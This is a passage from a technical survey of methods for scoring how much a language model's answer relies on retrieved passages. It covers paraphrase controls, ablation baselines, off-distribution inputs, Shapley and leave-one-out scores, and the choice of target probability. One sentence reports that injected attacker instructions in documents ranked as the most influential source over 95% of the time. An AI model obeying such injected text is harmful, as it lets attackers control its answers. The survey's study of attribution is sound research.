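A handwritten rewording of a reasoning step may have little effect because the model disregards text it would not have written, so a low score doesn't show that the step was unimportant. This is less of a concern for retrieved passages, which other people wrote. The model also can't regenerate a passage from the preceding text, as it can a reasoning step. The closest substitute is probably the next passage that the search component would have returned, after discarding any that state the same fact.

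### Paraphrases that lose or add facts

Both uses of a paraphrase assume that the meaning stays the same, and it often doesn't. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a paraphrase that changed a question about a person's nationality into one about their "ethnic background", which "American" no longer clearly answers. Accuracy on the paraphrases was 7 to 9 points lower when the paraphrasing model wasn't given the correct answer than when it was. An audit should give the paraphrasing model the answer being examined, whether or not it is correct, and instruct it to keep whatever in the passage supports that answer.

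Long paraphrases can add facts. For one of the colourful edits, Yang and colleagues needed a paraphrase much longer than the original vignette, in which the patient asked whether to worry about an ache after sneezing. The paraphrase adds that the ache isn't a sharp stab and asks whether to "consider this urgent". These changes could easily influence a model deciding whether the patient needs a clinic.

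If a paraphrase loses or adds a fact, the effect depends on whether the analyst uses it as a control edit or as a baseline. In a control edit, the lost or added fact usually makes the answer change more, so a real effect of deletion may not stand out. Yang and colleagues accept this because it makes their test conservative. In a baseline, a lost fact produces a high score that looks like reliance on wording, while an added fact can make the score negative. For example, a paraphrase that replaces an ambiguous "he" with "Charlie" may support the answer better than the original passage did.

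Automatic checks that a paraphrase preserves meaning are useful, but they make mistakes. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a tool with 68 kinds of small edit and uses a language model to judge whether they preserve meaning. On average, the judge said that 67% of edits a real user might make preserved meaning, compared with 15% of edits meant to change the content. Some of the realistic edits add an emotional plea or a persona, which a judge can reasonably count as a change in meaning. But the judge also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". An auditor should read at least the paraphrases that changed the answer most.

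Even harmless edits can change answers. Tran gives twelve examples from a science test in which an edit as small as a doubled space turned a correct answer into a wrong one. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often this happens. Swapping easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers but left its accuracy almost unchanged, because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. Researchers using a control edit should therefore compare the model's answers before and after the edit, not just its accuracy.

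## How can a source's effect be told from the effect of an unnatural input?

A reliance score combines the effect of the lost information with the effect of giving the model an off-distribution input. When Yan and colleagues replaced passages with average embeddings, for example, almost all of the 1.70-nat effect came from the mask itself.

A single score combines the source's effect with the effect of the unnatural input, so an analyst can't separate the two from that score alone. Researchers have tried to reduce the second effect by using less disruptive replacements, averaging over many replacements, using random alterations as controls, and training the model further to get it used to altered inputs.

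### Why unfamiliar inputs make scores hard to interpret

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examined the problem in text classifiers. They started from Hooker and colleagues' 2019 argument that when a model does worse after words are removed, it is hard to tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop.

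Hase and colleagues consider this argument incomplete. For a single trained model, the cause of the changed prediction is clear, because the analyst replaced some words and the prediction changed. A model familiar with such inputs would have been trained differently, so it would be a different model.

Their own objection is that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On an off-distribution input, the prediction may depend largely on factors the data didn't determine, such as the random weights the model started with. Their example is a version of BERT, an older language model, trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To score a word, an analyst replaces it with BERT's mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training, so the data didn't teach the model how to classify it.

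Suppose two copies of this model start from different random weights, and both give "happy" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.80, "happy" scores 0.45 in the first copy and 0.15 in the second, although both copies learned the same thing about the word. (These figures are invented.)

### Which replacement disrupts a model least?

Hase and colleagues then compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words by

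- blocking attention to them,
- replacing them with the mask token,
- deleting them,
- setting their embeddings to zero, or
- averaging the model's predictions over plausible substitute words.

The same words were missing in each comparison, so the paper attributed differences in accuracy to how far off-distribution the inputs were. Accuracy was highest when attention to the missing words was blocked or when the mask token replaced them. Deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points less accurate than blocking attention, and zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points less accurate than the mask token. Averaging over substitute words was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method.

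That last result suggests that accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unnatural an input is. If "dull" replaces "gorgeous", the sentence still reads naturally but supports the opposite answer. Some of the lost accuracy probably came from the meaning of the new words.

### Training a model on altered inputs

Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training to make altered inputs familiar to the model. They add a second copy of every training example, remove between 50% and 95% of the copy's words at random, and keep the correct label. This raised accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary test inputs by 0.7 points on average. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the replacement methods tested with it.

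The training also changed the importance scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the researchers used random search to find the words whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. Removing them lowered confidence by an average of 56 points in the ordinary models, but only 32 in the retrained models.

Hase and colleagues also ran the reverse test on sentence pairs, searching for a few words that would preserve the model's confidence on their own. The ordinary models were slightly more confident with these words than with the full text, while the retrained models were 15 points less confident. The researchers explain that off-distribution inputs make it easier to find sets of words that push confidence close to 0 or 1. An analyst who tries many alterations and reports the largest effect may therefore have found an input that the model handles strangely.

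### Averaging over plausible replacements

As noted earlier, an analyst can average over several replacements instead of relying on one. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) does this for individual words:

1. Hide the word and have BERT estimate the probability of every possible word in its place.
2. Discard candidates whose probability is below a threshold.
3. Run the model under study with each remaining candidate.
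4. Average its predictions, weighting each by the candidate's probability.

Without the threshold, the calculation is

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}} p(y \mid \tilde{x}, x_{-i})\, p(\tilde{x} \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $y$ is the prediction, $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, and $\tilde{x}$ is a candidate.

An analyst can't list every possible passage, but can draw a sample of $m$ replacement passages $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and compute

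$$R_i = T(C) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} T(C_i^{s_k}).$$

If the target is log-probability, the score depends on whether the analyst averages before or after taking the logarithm. Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.90, and two replacements give it 0.90 and 0.10. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.50 and a score of 0.59 nats. Averaging the logarithms, as in the formula above, gives a score of 1.10 nats, because the logarithm gives more weight to the replacement that lowered the probability to 0.10.

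### Should the replacement fit the remaining text?

Replacing words with BERT's proposals is conditional replacement, because BERT uses the rest of the sentence to propose words that fit the context. Independent replacement ignores the remaining text and draws from the data as a whole. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists "observational" as another name for conditional Shapley values, and "marginal" and "interventional" as names for those based on independent replacement.

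Suppose a question asks when a bridge opened, and all five retrieved passages are about that bridge. A conditional replacement for one passage will probably be another passage about the bridge, perhaps with the same date. The original passage would then score close to zero even if the model took the date from it. An independent draw might be a passage about volcanoes. That removes the date, but a search is unlikely to return four passages about a bridge and one about volcanoes.

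Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how conditional replacement can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Their model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output is simply the first input:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1.$$

In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above its average.

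With conditional replacement, knowing either input reveals the other, so the Shapley value splits the 0.5 equally and gives 0.25 to each input, including the one the model never uses. With independent replacement, the input the model uses gets 0.5 and the unused input gets 0.

Leave-one-out fails differently in this example, giving both inputs a score of 0 although the first completely determines the output. If the analyst removes the first input and draws a replacement that fits the second, the replacement is always 1, so the output doesn't change. Independent replacement again gives the correct scores, 0.5 for the first input and 0 for the second.

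Janzing and colleagues favour independent replacement because the analyst wants to know how the program responds to its inputs. Two inputs may be related in the world, but changing one by hand does not change the other. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example to show that conditional scores can mislead, especially when inputs are highly correlated. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) concludes that nobody should use conditional replacement for correlated inputs.

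Independent replacement can create combinations that never occur in the data. In the example, it gives the model a 1 and a 0 together. The formula specifies the output for that pair, but Hase and colleagues warn that a trained network's output could depend on its random starting weights.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both choices have serious problems, because conditional replacement also requires a model of how the inputs are related. It also describes a disagreement about the aim. Some researchers want to credit an input that influences the output only through its relation to other inputs, while others consider that paradoxical.

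For an auditor who asks which passage a model used, the causal argument is more convincing, because a passage shouldn't lose credit when its neighbours make its contents predictable. But replacing a passage independently of its neighbours may still make the prompt less natural.

### Testing replacements on a known rule

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested the choice of baseline on a task they understood completely. They trained small networks to recognise correctly nested strings of two kinds of bracket. The networks made no errors on the test set, so they must have learned which brackets belong together. Jumelet and Zuidema then removed pairs of brackets and checked whether the matching pairs had the largest effect. In the table, a score of 1 means the method always ranked the correct partner first, and chance is about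 0.5.

| Replacement | Brackets | English sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embeddings | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Independent draw, one symbol at a time | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Independent draw, missing symbols together | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Conditional draw | 0.96 | not tested |

Conditional replacement did best of these four on brackets, but drawing the missing symbols together did almost as well. The language was simple enough that the researchers could generate all its strings up to a set length and draw exactly from those that fit. For ordinary text, an analyst needs another language model to approximate this.

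Swapping each bracket for one of the other kind worked even better, giving a perfect score of 1. The swap keeps the structure and changes every symbol, but natural language has no obvious equivalent.

The results were very different for RoBERTa, which judged whether English sentences were grammatical. Zero embeddings did well, while independent replacement was no better than chance, though it did better when Jumelet and Zuidema used a Shapley-based measure instead of removing pairs. They compared the English results with a parser's analysis of which words depend on each other, and RoBERTa may not use that structure. Even so, a replacement that works on a simple language may not work on natural text.

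### Can a baseline remove information and still look natural?

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied the same problem in image classifiers. They propose that a good baseline should remove information without making the image too unlike the model's training data. They tested existing baselines, such as noise, blank pixels and local averages, for both properties. They measured removal by how far the model's raw class scores fell, and unnaturalness by comparing the model's internal representation of the altered image with the closest one from a real image.

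None of the existing baselines did well at both removing information and keeping the image close to the training data. Those that removed more information also moved the image further from that data. The researchers then built a new baseline by searching for an image that makes the activations in the model's penultimate layer close to zero. This improved the trade-off but didn't eliminate it, and every model needs its own image.

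They also reject replacements generated to fit the rest of an image. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the analyst removes the snowy background and an image generator fills the gap with more snow, the evidence the classifier relied on is still there. The same problem arises when one bridge passage is replaced with another.

Picard and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can reverse a ranking even in a linear model, which multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Setting an input to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, while adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by $w_i/2$ on average. Suppose the inputs are 6 and 1, with weights 1 and 3. Zeroing each input changes the output by 6 and 3 respectively, so the first input looks more important. Adding noise changes it by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second looks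 more important. A linear model has no unusual reaction to unfamiliar inputs, so the two rankings disagree only because the baselines measure different things.

The direction of the test also mattered. When the researchers started with a blank image and restored the most important pixels first, about 80% of the score came from off-distribution images. When they instead removed pixels from the real image, most of the score came from images close to the training data. If text behaves similarly, keeping only one source will generally be riskier than removing one.

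### Random words as controls

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, leave the model unchanged and compare each alteration with random ones of the same size. They test explanations that mark the most important tokens in a text, based either on attention weights or on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token. For each text, they

1. keep the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest,
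2. delete the rest or replace them with tokens from other examples, which they call retrieval infill,
3. measure how much of the original prediction remains, and
4. repeat the test with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens.

The third step uses the ratio

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(x^{r}) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)},$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction, $x$ is the full text, $x^{r}$ is the altered text, and $\varnothing$ is an empty one. A value of 1 means that the kept tokens preserve the whole prediction, and 0 means that they do no better than an empty text.

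In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gives 0.72, so the ratio is 0.79. With retrieval infill, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the score falls to 0.61, and the ratio is 0.39.

The final result is the win rate, the share of random sets that the explanation's tokens beat. In the example, the win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with infill. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence that the explanation identified important tokens.

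The random sets matter because altering a text usually changes the prediction, whichever tokens the analyst chooses. In a separate test on written reasoning, removing the steps that mattered most to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers scored 0.95 on an older measure without random controls, but the win rate was only 19%. The two measures disagreed in 53 of 120 such comparisons, and in 49 of those 53, only the older measure gave a positive result.

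### When deletion and infill disagree

The main experiment tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: judging the sentiment of short reviews, the sentiment of long reviews, the topic of news articles, and whether one sentence follows from another. Each combination of model and task used 500 examples. For explanations based on attention, switching from deletion to infill moved the win rate across 55% in 5 of the 28 comparisons.

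| Model and task | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, short reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B, short reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2-2.6B, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, long reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |

The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 is exceptional. Across the three tasks with short texts, deletion gave a higher win rate in two-thirds of the comparisons, but the median difference was only 1.7 points. The average difference was 4.6 points, or 2.7 without the Llama 3.2 case. That gap also nearly disappeared when the explanation used gradients, with win rates of about 84% for deletion and 83% for infill. The gap therefore depended on which tokens the explanation selected as well as on the model and the task.

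Long reviews often showed the opposite pattern, with infill giving a higher win rate for four of the seven models. Llama 3.2's rate rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages the input severely, while infill preserves its length. If so, neither method is consistently more cautious.

These results also show that random controls don't completely solve the problem. The selected tokens and the random sets undergo the same operation, so damage that affects both equally can't change the win rate. But the win rate depended on the operation, so the choice between deletion and infill must also change which tokens seem to matter.

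Basu and Chakraborty present infill as a more natural alternative to deletion, but it can produce phrases like "gorgeous a seductive an", which is unnatural even though its tokens come from real reviews. Their comparison is mostly between two kinds of unnatural input. When both give the same result, the evidence is stronger, but the same distortion could still affect both.

They left mask tokens out of the main experiment because those worked badly in generative models. In a small test on GPT-2, the win rate was about 60% with deletion and 13% with mask tokens. Hase and colleagues had found mask tokens to be among the least disruptive replacements, but BERT and RoBERTa learn language by filling in masked words and GPT-2 doesn't, so a replacement that suits one kind of model can fail on another.

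### From tokens to passages

*ICE* measures whether explanations pick out important tokens, not how much an answer relied on a retrieved passage. Keeping only a fifth of a text's tokens usually destroys its grammar, while deleting one of five passages leaves the other four readable. The distortion from unnatural input is therefore probably smaller when whole passages are removed, although *ICE* doesn't test this. Subset methods that remove half the sentences at random are closer to the conditions it tested.

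The size of the unit can change the score considerably. In a preliminary test on 50 mathematics problems, Basu and Chakraborty measured how necessary the important parts of a DeepSeek model's reasoning were. The score was 0.13 for tokens and 0.80 for complete steps.

Random controls are also harder to construct for passages. If a context has five passages, an auditor can compare each one with only four others, so even the highest-scoring passage gets $p = 1/5$ under the permutation formula used earlier for paraphrases. The auditor could instead delete random runs of consecutive sentences as long as the passage. This creates a similar gap and allows more comparisons, but some runs will contain relevant information, which makes the test more conservative.

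### Adapting the model or testing it as deployed

The alternative is to adapt the model to altered inputs before measuring anything. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with parts removed at random. The test then removes a random selection of the parts that an explanation marks as important, but never a larger share of the input than was removed in training. If training removed up to 10% of a 200-token text, for example, the test removes at most 20 tokens, even if the explanation marks 60 as important.

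An older method, ROAR, removes the parts of each input that an explanation marks as important, then retrains the model on the altered inputs. The model can then learn to infer the correct answer from which parts are missing, and each explanation method needs its own retrained model. Zheng and colleagues avoid both problems by removing parts at random during training.

Zheng and colleagues evaluated F-Fidelity by adding increasing amounts of noise to good explanations, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. For one explanation method on the CIFAR-100 image set, the ordinary removal test ranked the explanations almost backwards, with a correlation of −0.81 with the correct order. F-Fidelity raised this to 0.60. On two text datasets, the ordinary test already ranked the explanations almost perfectly, so fine-tuning had little to improve. That result is for LSTMs, an older type of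 network, and may not hold for the Transformers they also tested or for current language models.

Adaptation can reduce a distortion that controls can only estimate, but critics object that the scores then describe a different model. Basu and Chakraborty argue that an auditor should test the model as deployed, while F-Fidelity tests how it would behave if it could handle altered inputs. Hase and colleagues similarly criticize methods that evaluate with a separate model. Their own proposal, Counterfactual Training, avoids this problem if the developer uses it before release and deploys the resulting model, but an outside auditor usually has to work with the model as it is.

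Adaptation causes another problem when reliance scores are used to tell whether an answer came from the context or from parametric memory. Both kinds of training reward the model for answering correctly when part of the input is missing. If the missing parts were retrieved passages, the model would learn to answer without them, and so would probably rely more on memory. Reliance scores would then fall partly because the distortion had shrunk and partly because the model had become less dependent on its context. For an audit of a deployed model, it is safer to leave the model unchanged and use at least two baselines, each with its own random controls.

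## What does the probability of the original answer show?

A reliance score depends on the target quantity as well as the ablation baseline. The most common target is the probability of the original answer under fixed-answer scoring. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses fixed-answer scoring to avoid the random variation that comes from sampling new text.

The probability of the original answer doesn't depend on whether the answer is true or whether the source supports it. If a model misreads a passage, deleting that passage makes the mistaken answer less probable, so the passage gets a high score. The same applies to prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a document to control the answer. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

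### Four scales for one probability

Let $p$ be the probability of the whole answer under some context, and $p_t$ the probability of its $t$-th token given the tokens before it. Besides $p$ itself, analysts use the summed log-probability, the per-token log-probability and the logit:

$$\ln p = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_t, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_t, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

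AttriBoT, by Liu and colleagues, uses the sum. Huo and colleagues use the per-token version for their Shapley values, partly because it registers small improvements that an exact-match test would score as zero.

Dividing by $n$ can't change the order of the sources for a given answer, because it scales every score by the same factor. But it matters when an auditor compares answers of different lengths or applies a threshold. A drop of 0.69 nats stays at 0.69 for a one-token answer but becomes 0.06 for a twelve-token one, so the source would pass a threshold of 0.1 nats per token in the first case but not in the second.

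ContextCite uses the logit because its linear surrogate can predict any number, and the logit has no limits, whereas $\ln p$ can't exceed 0.

The logit and the log-probability are nearly the same when the answer is improbable. This follows from

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln p - \ln(1-p),$$

because $-\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $p$ when $p$ is small. Long answers are often improbable as a whole even if the model is confident at every step. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.90 each give a total of about 0.005. The table shows what happens when deleting a source halves the probability of a short answer and of a long one.

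| Answer | $p$ before | $p$ after | Drop in $\ln p$ | Drop in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 2.40 |
| Fifty tokens | 0.0052 | 0.0026 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Some long answers are highly probable, though, such as a sentence copied word for word from a passage. For these answers, the logit magnifies small changes in probability. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the logit, slightly more than raising it from 0.10 to 0.50. ContextCite can therefore give a large weight to a source that makes a near-certain answer marginally more certain.

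### Why the scale can't change a leave-one-out ranking

Let $p_C$ be the answer's probability with the full context and $p_i$ its probability with source $i$ altered. Let $f$ be any scale that always rises with the probability, as the logarithm and the logit do. The leave-one-out score on that scale is

$$R_i = f(p_C) - f(p_i).$$

The first term is the same for every source, so source $i$ outranks source $j$ exactly when $f(p_i) < f(p_j)$. Because $f$ is strictly increasing, this is equivalent to $p_i < p_j$. Probability, log-probability and logit therefore rank the sources in the same order. They also give each score the same sign, because $R_i$ is positive exactly when $p_i < p_C$.

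Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, state the same result for leave-one-out scores of training examples. They add that the ranking is stable, but the values, and therefore the gaps between sources, still depend on the scale.

The proof assumes a single answer and a single altered context per source. With several replacement texts, the score depends on whether the analyst averages before or after changing the scale, and even its sign can change. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.88 with the original passage, and 0.985 and 0.50 with two replacements. The replacements average 0.74, so the passage scores +0.14 and seems to support the answer. On the logit scale, the original is at 1.99 and the replacements average 2.09, so the passage scores −0.10 and seems to oppose the answer.

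*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) found such disagreements in simple statistical models with two inputs. Shapley values for the same prediction could differ in sign, and in which input mattered most, depending on whether the target was the log-odds (the logit), the probability or the final yes-or-no decision. For leave-one-out, an analyst can avoid the problem by averaging the probabilities before changing the scale.

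### How the scale can reverse a Shapley ranking

Subset methods average over many contexts, so they lose the guarantee even with plain deletion. The difference between the Shapley values of two sources A and B is

$$\phi_A - \phi_B = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{A,B\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-2)!}{(K-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{A\}) - v(S \cup \{B\})\bigr].$$

Each bracket compares A with B alongside the same set of other sources. With only one other source, C, the sum has two terms of equal weight:

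$$\phi_A - \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl([v(A)-v(B)] + [v(A,C)-v(B,C)]\bigr).$$

Suppose A hints at the answer by itself, while B is useless alone but nearly settles the question together with C. The invented probabilities are:

| Sources present | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| None, only B, or only C | 0.01 |
| Only A, or A and B | 0.10 |
| A and C | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.80 |
| All three | 0.90 |

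On the probability scale, the difference is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.09 - 0.20) = -0.055$, so B ranks above A. On the log-probability scale it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 10 - \ln \tfrac{4}{3}) \approx +1.01$, so A ranks above B. The full scores are:

| Method and target | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, probability | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.48 | C, B, A |
| Shapley, log-probability | 1.87 | 0.87 | 1.76 | A, C, B |
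| Shapley, logit | 2.30 | 1.59 | 2.90 | C, A, B |
| Leave-one-out, probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | C, B, A |
| Leave-one-out, log-probability | 0.12 | 0.41 | 2.20 | C, B, A |
| Leave-one-out, logit | 0.81 | 1.79 | 4.39 | C, B, A |

The Shapley values rank the sources differently on each scale, and A moves from last to first. The order changes because the logarithm measures ratios. An increase from 0.01 to 0.10 is tenfold and adds 2.30 nats, while an increase from 0.60 to 0.80 adds only 0.29.

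For most audits, that is a reason to be careful with log-probability in a subset method. A ranks first because of the difference between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.10, but at either probability the model would almost certainly have written something else, so the difference has little bearing on the answer a user saw.

ContextCite's surrogate has the same weakness. When it is fitted to all eight contexts without a penalty, the difference between its weights for A and B follows exactly the same formula. On the logit scale the difference is +0.71, so A gets the larger weight, but a surrogate fitted to plain probabilities would give B the larger weight.

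Two sources can switch ranks between scales only if adding A gives the higher probability with some sets of other sources and adding B does with others. If adding A always gives a higher probability than adding B to the same set, every bracket is positive on every scale, and A ranks above B on all of them. Once analysts have stored the answer's probability for each altered context, they can test for reversals by recomputing the scores on another scale, without running the model again.

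Diehl and Wilson found this effect in real data, although they scored training examples rather than passages. In two regression tasks, they measured a model's performance by its mean squared error and by the square root of that error. These two measures always rank models identically, but switching between them moved many training examples up or down the Shapley ranking. The switch had a similar effect on the Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally, as ContextCite does. Diehl and Wilson warn that someone with an interest in the result could choose the scale that favours a particular contributor. An auditor can guard against this by fixing the scale before seeing any scores.

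### What happened when one experiment changed the target

Nguyen used 120 short factual questions to test the effect of the target quantity in OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model. Nguyen scored each prompt token with Integrated Gradients, which starts from an input whose embeddings are all zero, moves in small steps to the real input, and adds up how sensitive the target is to each token along the way. The table compares the resulting token rankings.

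| Comparison | Rank correlation | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Raw score and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Answer's earlier tokens eligible and held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |

A token's raw score is the number a model gives it before converting the scores of all possible tokens into probabilities. Nguyen calls this a logit, but ContextCite uses that word for a different quantity, which depends only on the answer's probability. The raw score of "Paris" can fall while its probability rises. Suppose "Paris" and "Lyon" are the only options, with raw scores of 10 and 9, so "Paris" has a probability of 0.73. If deleting a passage lowers the scores to 9 and 7, the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.88. The passage then gets a positive reliance score when the target is the raw score and a negative one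 when the target is the probability, so the leave-one-out guarantee doesn't cover raw scores.

The disagreement between log-probability and probability has the same cause as the Shapley reversal. At any single point, the two sensitivities differ only by a common factor:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p\,\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial x_i}.$$

They would therefore rank the tokens identically if the method used only one point. But Integrated Gradients averages over many points, and the probability target gives more weight to those where the answer is more probable.

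Some of the disagreement may be numerical error. The token scores should add up to the total change in the target, but on this model the median error was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. The model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and which ones it chooses can change abruptly between steps. Keeping that choice fixed reduced the error to 17% with 200 steps. The rankings still contained useful information, since deleting tokens in ranked order beat deleting them in random orders for 91% of the answer tokens tested.

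The correlations come from one method on one small model, and are for tokens rather than passages. They show that the choice of target can matter a good deal in practice, but not how much it would change a ranking of five retrieved passages.

### When the answer gives itself away

The last row of the table covers the answer's prefix, the part of the answer before the token under study. When the prefix could receive credit, it received 29% of the total and the question received 25%. The rest went to the system prompt and formatting tokens. Holding the prefix fixed removed its credit and also changed the prompt tokens' ranking by credit. One likely reason is that the model now had the complete prefix at every step of the calculation, so prompt tokens that only repeated information from the prefix would have mattered less.

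Fixed-answer scoring has the same effect on passages. Suppose a passage gives a bridge's opening date, and the model writes: "The bridge opened in 1932. By 1982 it was 50 years old." The analyst deletes the passage and scores the original answer:

1. The model reaches "1932" without having seen the date, so the probability of that token falls sharply, perhaps by 2.3 nats.
2. Fixed-answer scoring then supplies "1932" anyway.
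3. The model can calculate the bridge's age from the first sentence, so the probability of "50" hardly changes.

The passage's score is about 2.3 for the whole answer, all of it from the first sentence, and near zero for the second sentence alone. The near-zero score is correct in the narrow sense that the second sentence doesn't need the passage once the first is in place. An auditor who used that score to find where the 50 came from would wrongly conclude that the passage played no part. ContextCite's scores for single statements have this limitation.

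A similar problem occurs in training, where a model sees the correct beginning of each answer and can often predict the rest by copying from it, without learning to make the difficult first choice. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes 2024 work by Bachmann and Nagarajan, who call this the Clever Hans cheat. In a reliance score, too, the first token that commits the model to a fact can carry nearly all the information about where the fact came from.

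### Tracing influence through the answer

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) propose a way to recover this hidden reliance. They score how much each answer sentence depends on every prompt sentence and every earlier answer sentence. They set negative scores to zero, rescale the rest so that each answer sentence's scores add to 1, and trace the influence back to the prompt.

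In the bridge example, suppose the first sentence takes 0.8 of its influence from the passage and 0.2 from the question. The second takes 0.1 from the passage, 0.2 from the question and 0.7 from the first sentence. The passage's total influence on the second sentence is then

$$0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.66.$$

Without the tracing step, it would be only 0.1.

They tested this on arithmetic word problems with added irrelevant sentences, aiming to find every sentence needed for the final answer. They measured coverage, the share of needed sentences whose credit is within 50% of an even split. The first row of the table uses the drop in the original answer's log-probability when end-of-text tokens replace a sentence. The second row uses the same replacements but measures the KL divergence, which is how far the model's probabilities for all possible tokens move. Each range covers four models.

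| Target | Coverage without tracing | Coverage with tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the original answer | 0.19–0.26 | 0.42–0.44 |
| KL divergence over all tokens | 0.37–0.44 | 0.45–0.50 |

Tracing helped with both targets, but much more with log-probability. The original answer's probability does not reflect how probability shifts among the alternatives. If deleting a sentence leaves "Paris" at 0.60 but moves 0.30 from "Lyon" to "Rome", the reliance score is 0, while the KL divergence is above 0. However, coverage is higher when credit is spread evenly, so part of the KL divergence's advantage may come from spreading credit more evenly rather than from identifying the right sentences more accurately.

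The rescaling step makes this method unsuitable for distinguishing context from parametric memory. The shares for each answer sentence always add up to 1 and go only to the prompt and earlier parts of the answer, so none is left for what the model already knew. Even a sentence written almost entirely from memory has all its credit divided among the prompt sentences. An auditor interested in memory should look at the scores before rescaling, or score the answer from the point where it first states the fact.

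### One token or the whole sentence?

Abbas and colleagues note that a sentence-level score averages over roughly a dozen tokens, only one of which carries the disputed value. The other tokens can also become more or less probable when a source is removed, because sources influence style and vocabulary as well as facts.

Suppose the answer is "The suspension bridge across the harbour opened to traffic in 1932." One passage is a table of opening dates. Another describes the bridge in almost the same words as the answer but doesn't give the date. The invented drops in log-probability are:

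| Deleted passage | Drop at "1932" | Drop over the other tokens | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of dates | 1.10 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Description | 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.55 |

The description ranks first for the whole sentence, and the table of dates ranks first for the date. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't change the sentence ranking, because it shrinks both scores by the same factor. Both rankings are valid, since the sentence score shows which passage did more to shape the sentence as written and the token score shows which one supplied the date. An auditor checking a factual claim usually wants the token score. Abbas and colleagues found that scoring the value's own token also helped to separate context from memory, though not significantly on every model.

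Token scoring should add up the log-probabilities of all the value's tokens, because some of them may be easy to predict without the source. Many models split a year into several tokens. The first two digits of "1932" may be easy to predict for any modern bridge, and the last digit may stay fairly probable because few endings are plausible after "193".

Even the full value can be too narrow a target if an earlier word already reveals something about it. In "The animal is an elephant", the word "an" rules out "tiger" before the model reaches the noun, so some of the reliance appears at "an". In a claim such as "the policy failed because it came too late", no single token expresses the fact, so the analyst has to score a longer phrase and accept that some of the result will reflect its wording.

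## What changes when the model is allowed to answer again?

Fixed-answer scoring measures how probable the original wording still is. Regeneration shows what the model would write instead, but the analyst then has to decide whether the new answer counts as different. A word-for-word comparison is easy but treats every rewording as a change. A semantic score compares meanings, which is usually closer to what an auditor wants to know but much harder to measure reliably.

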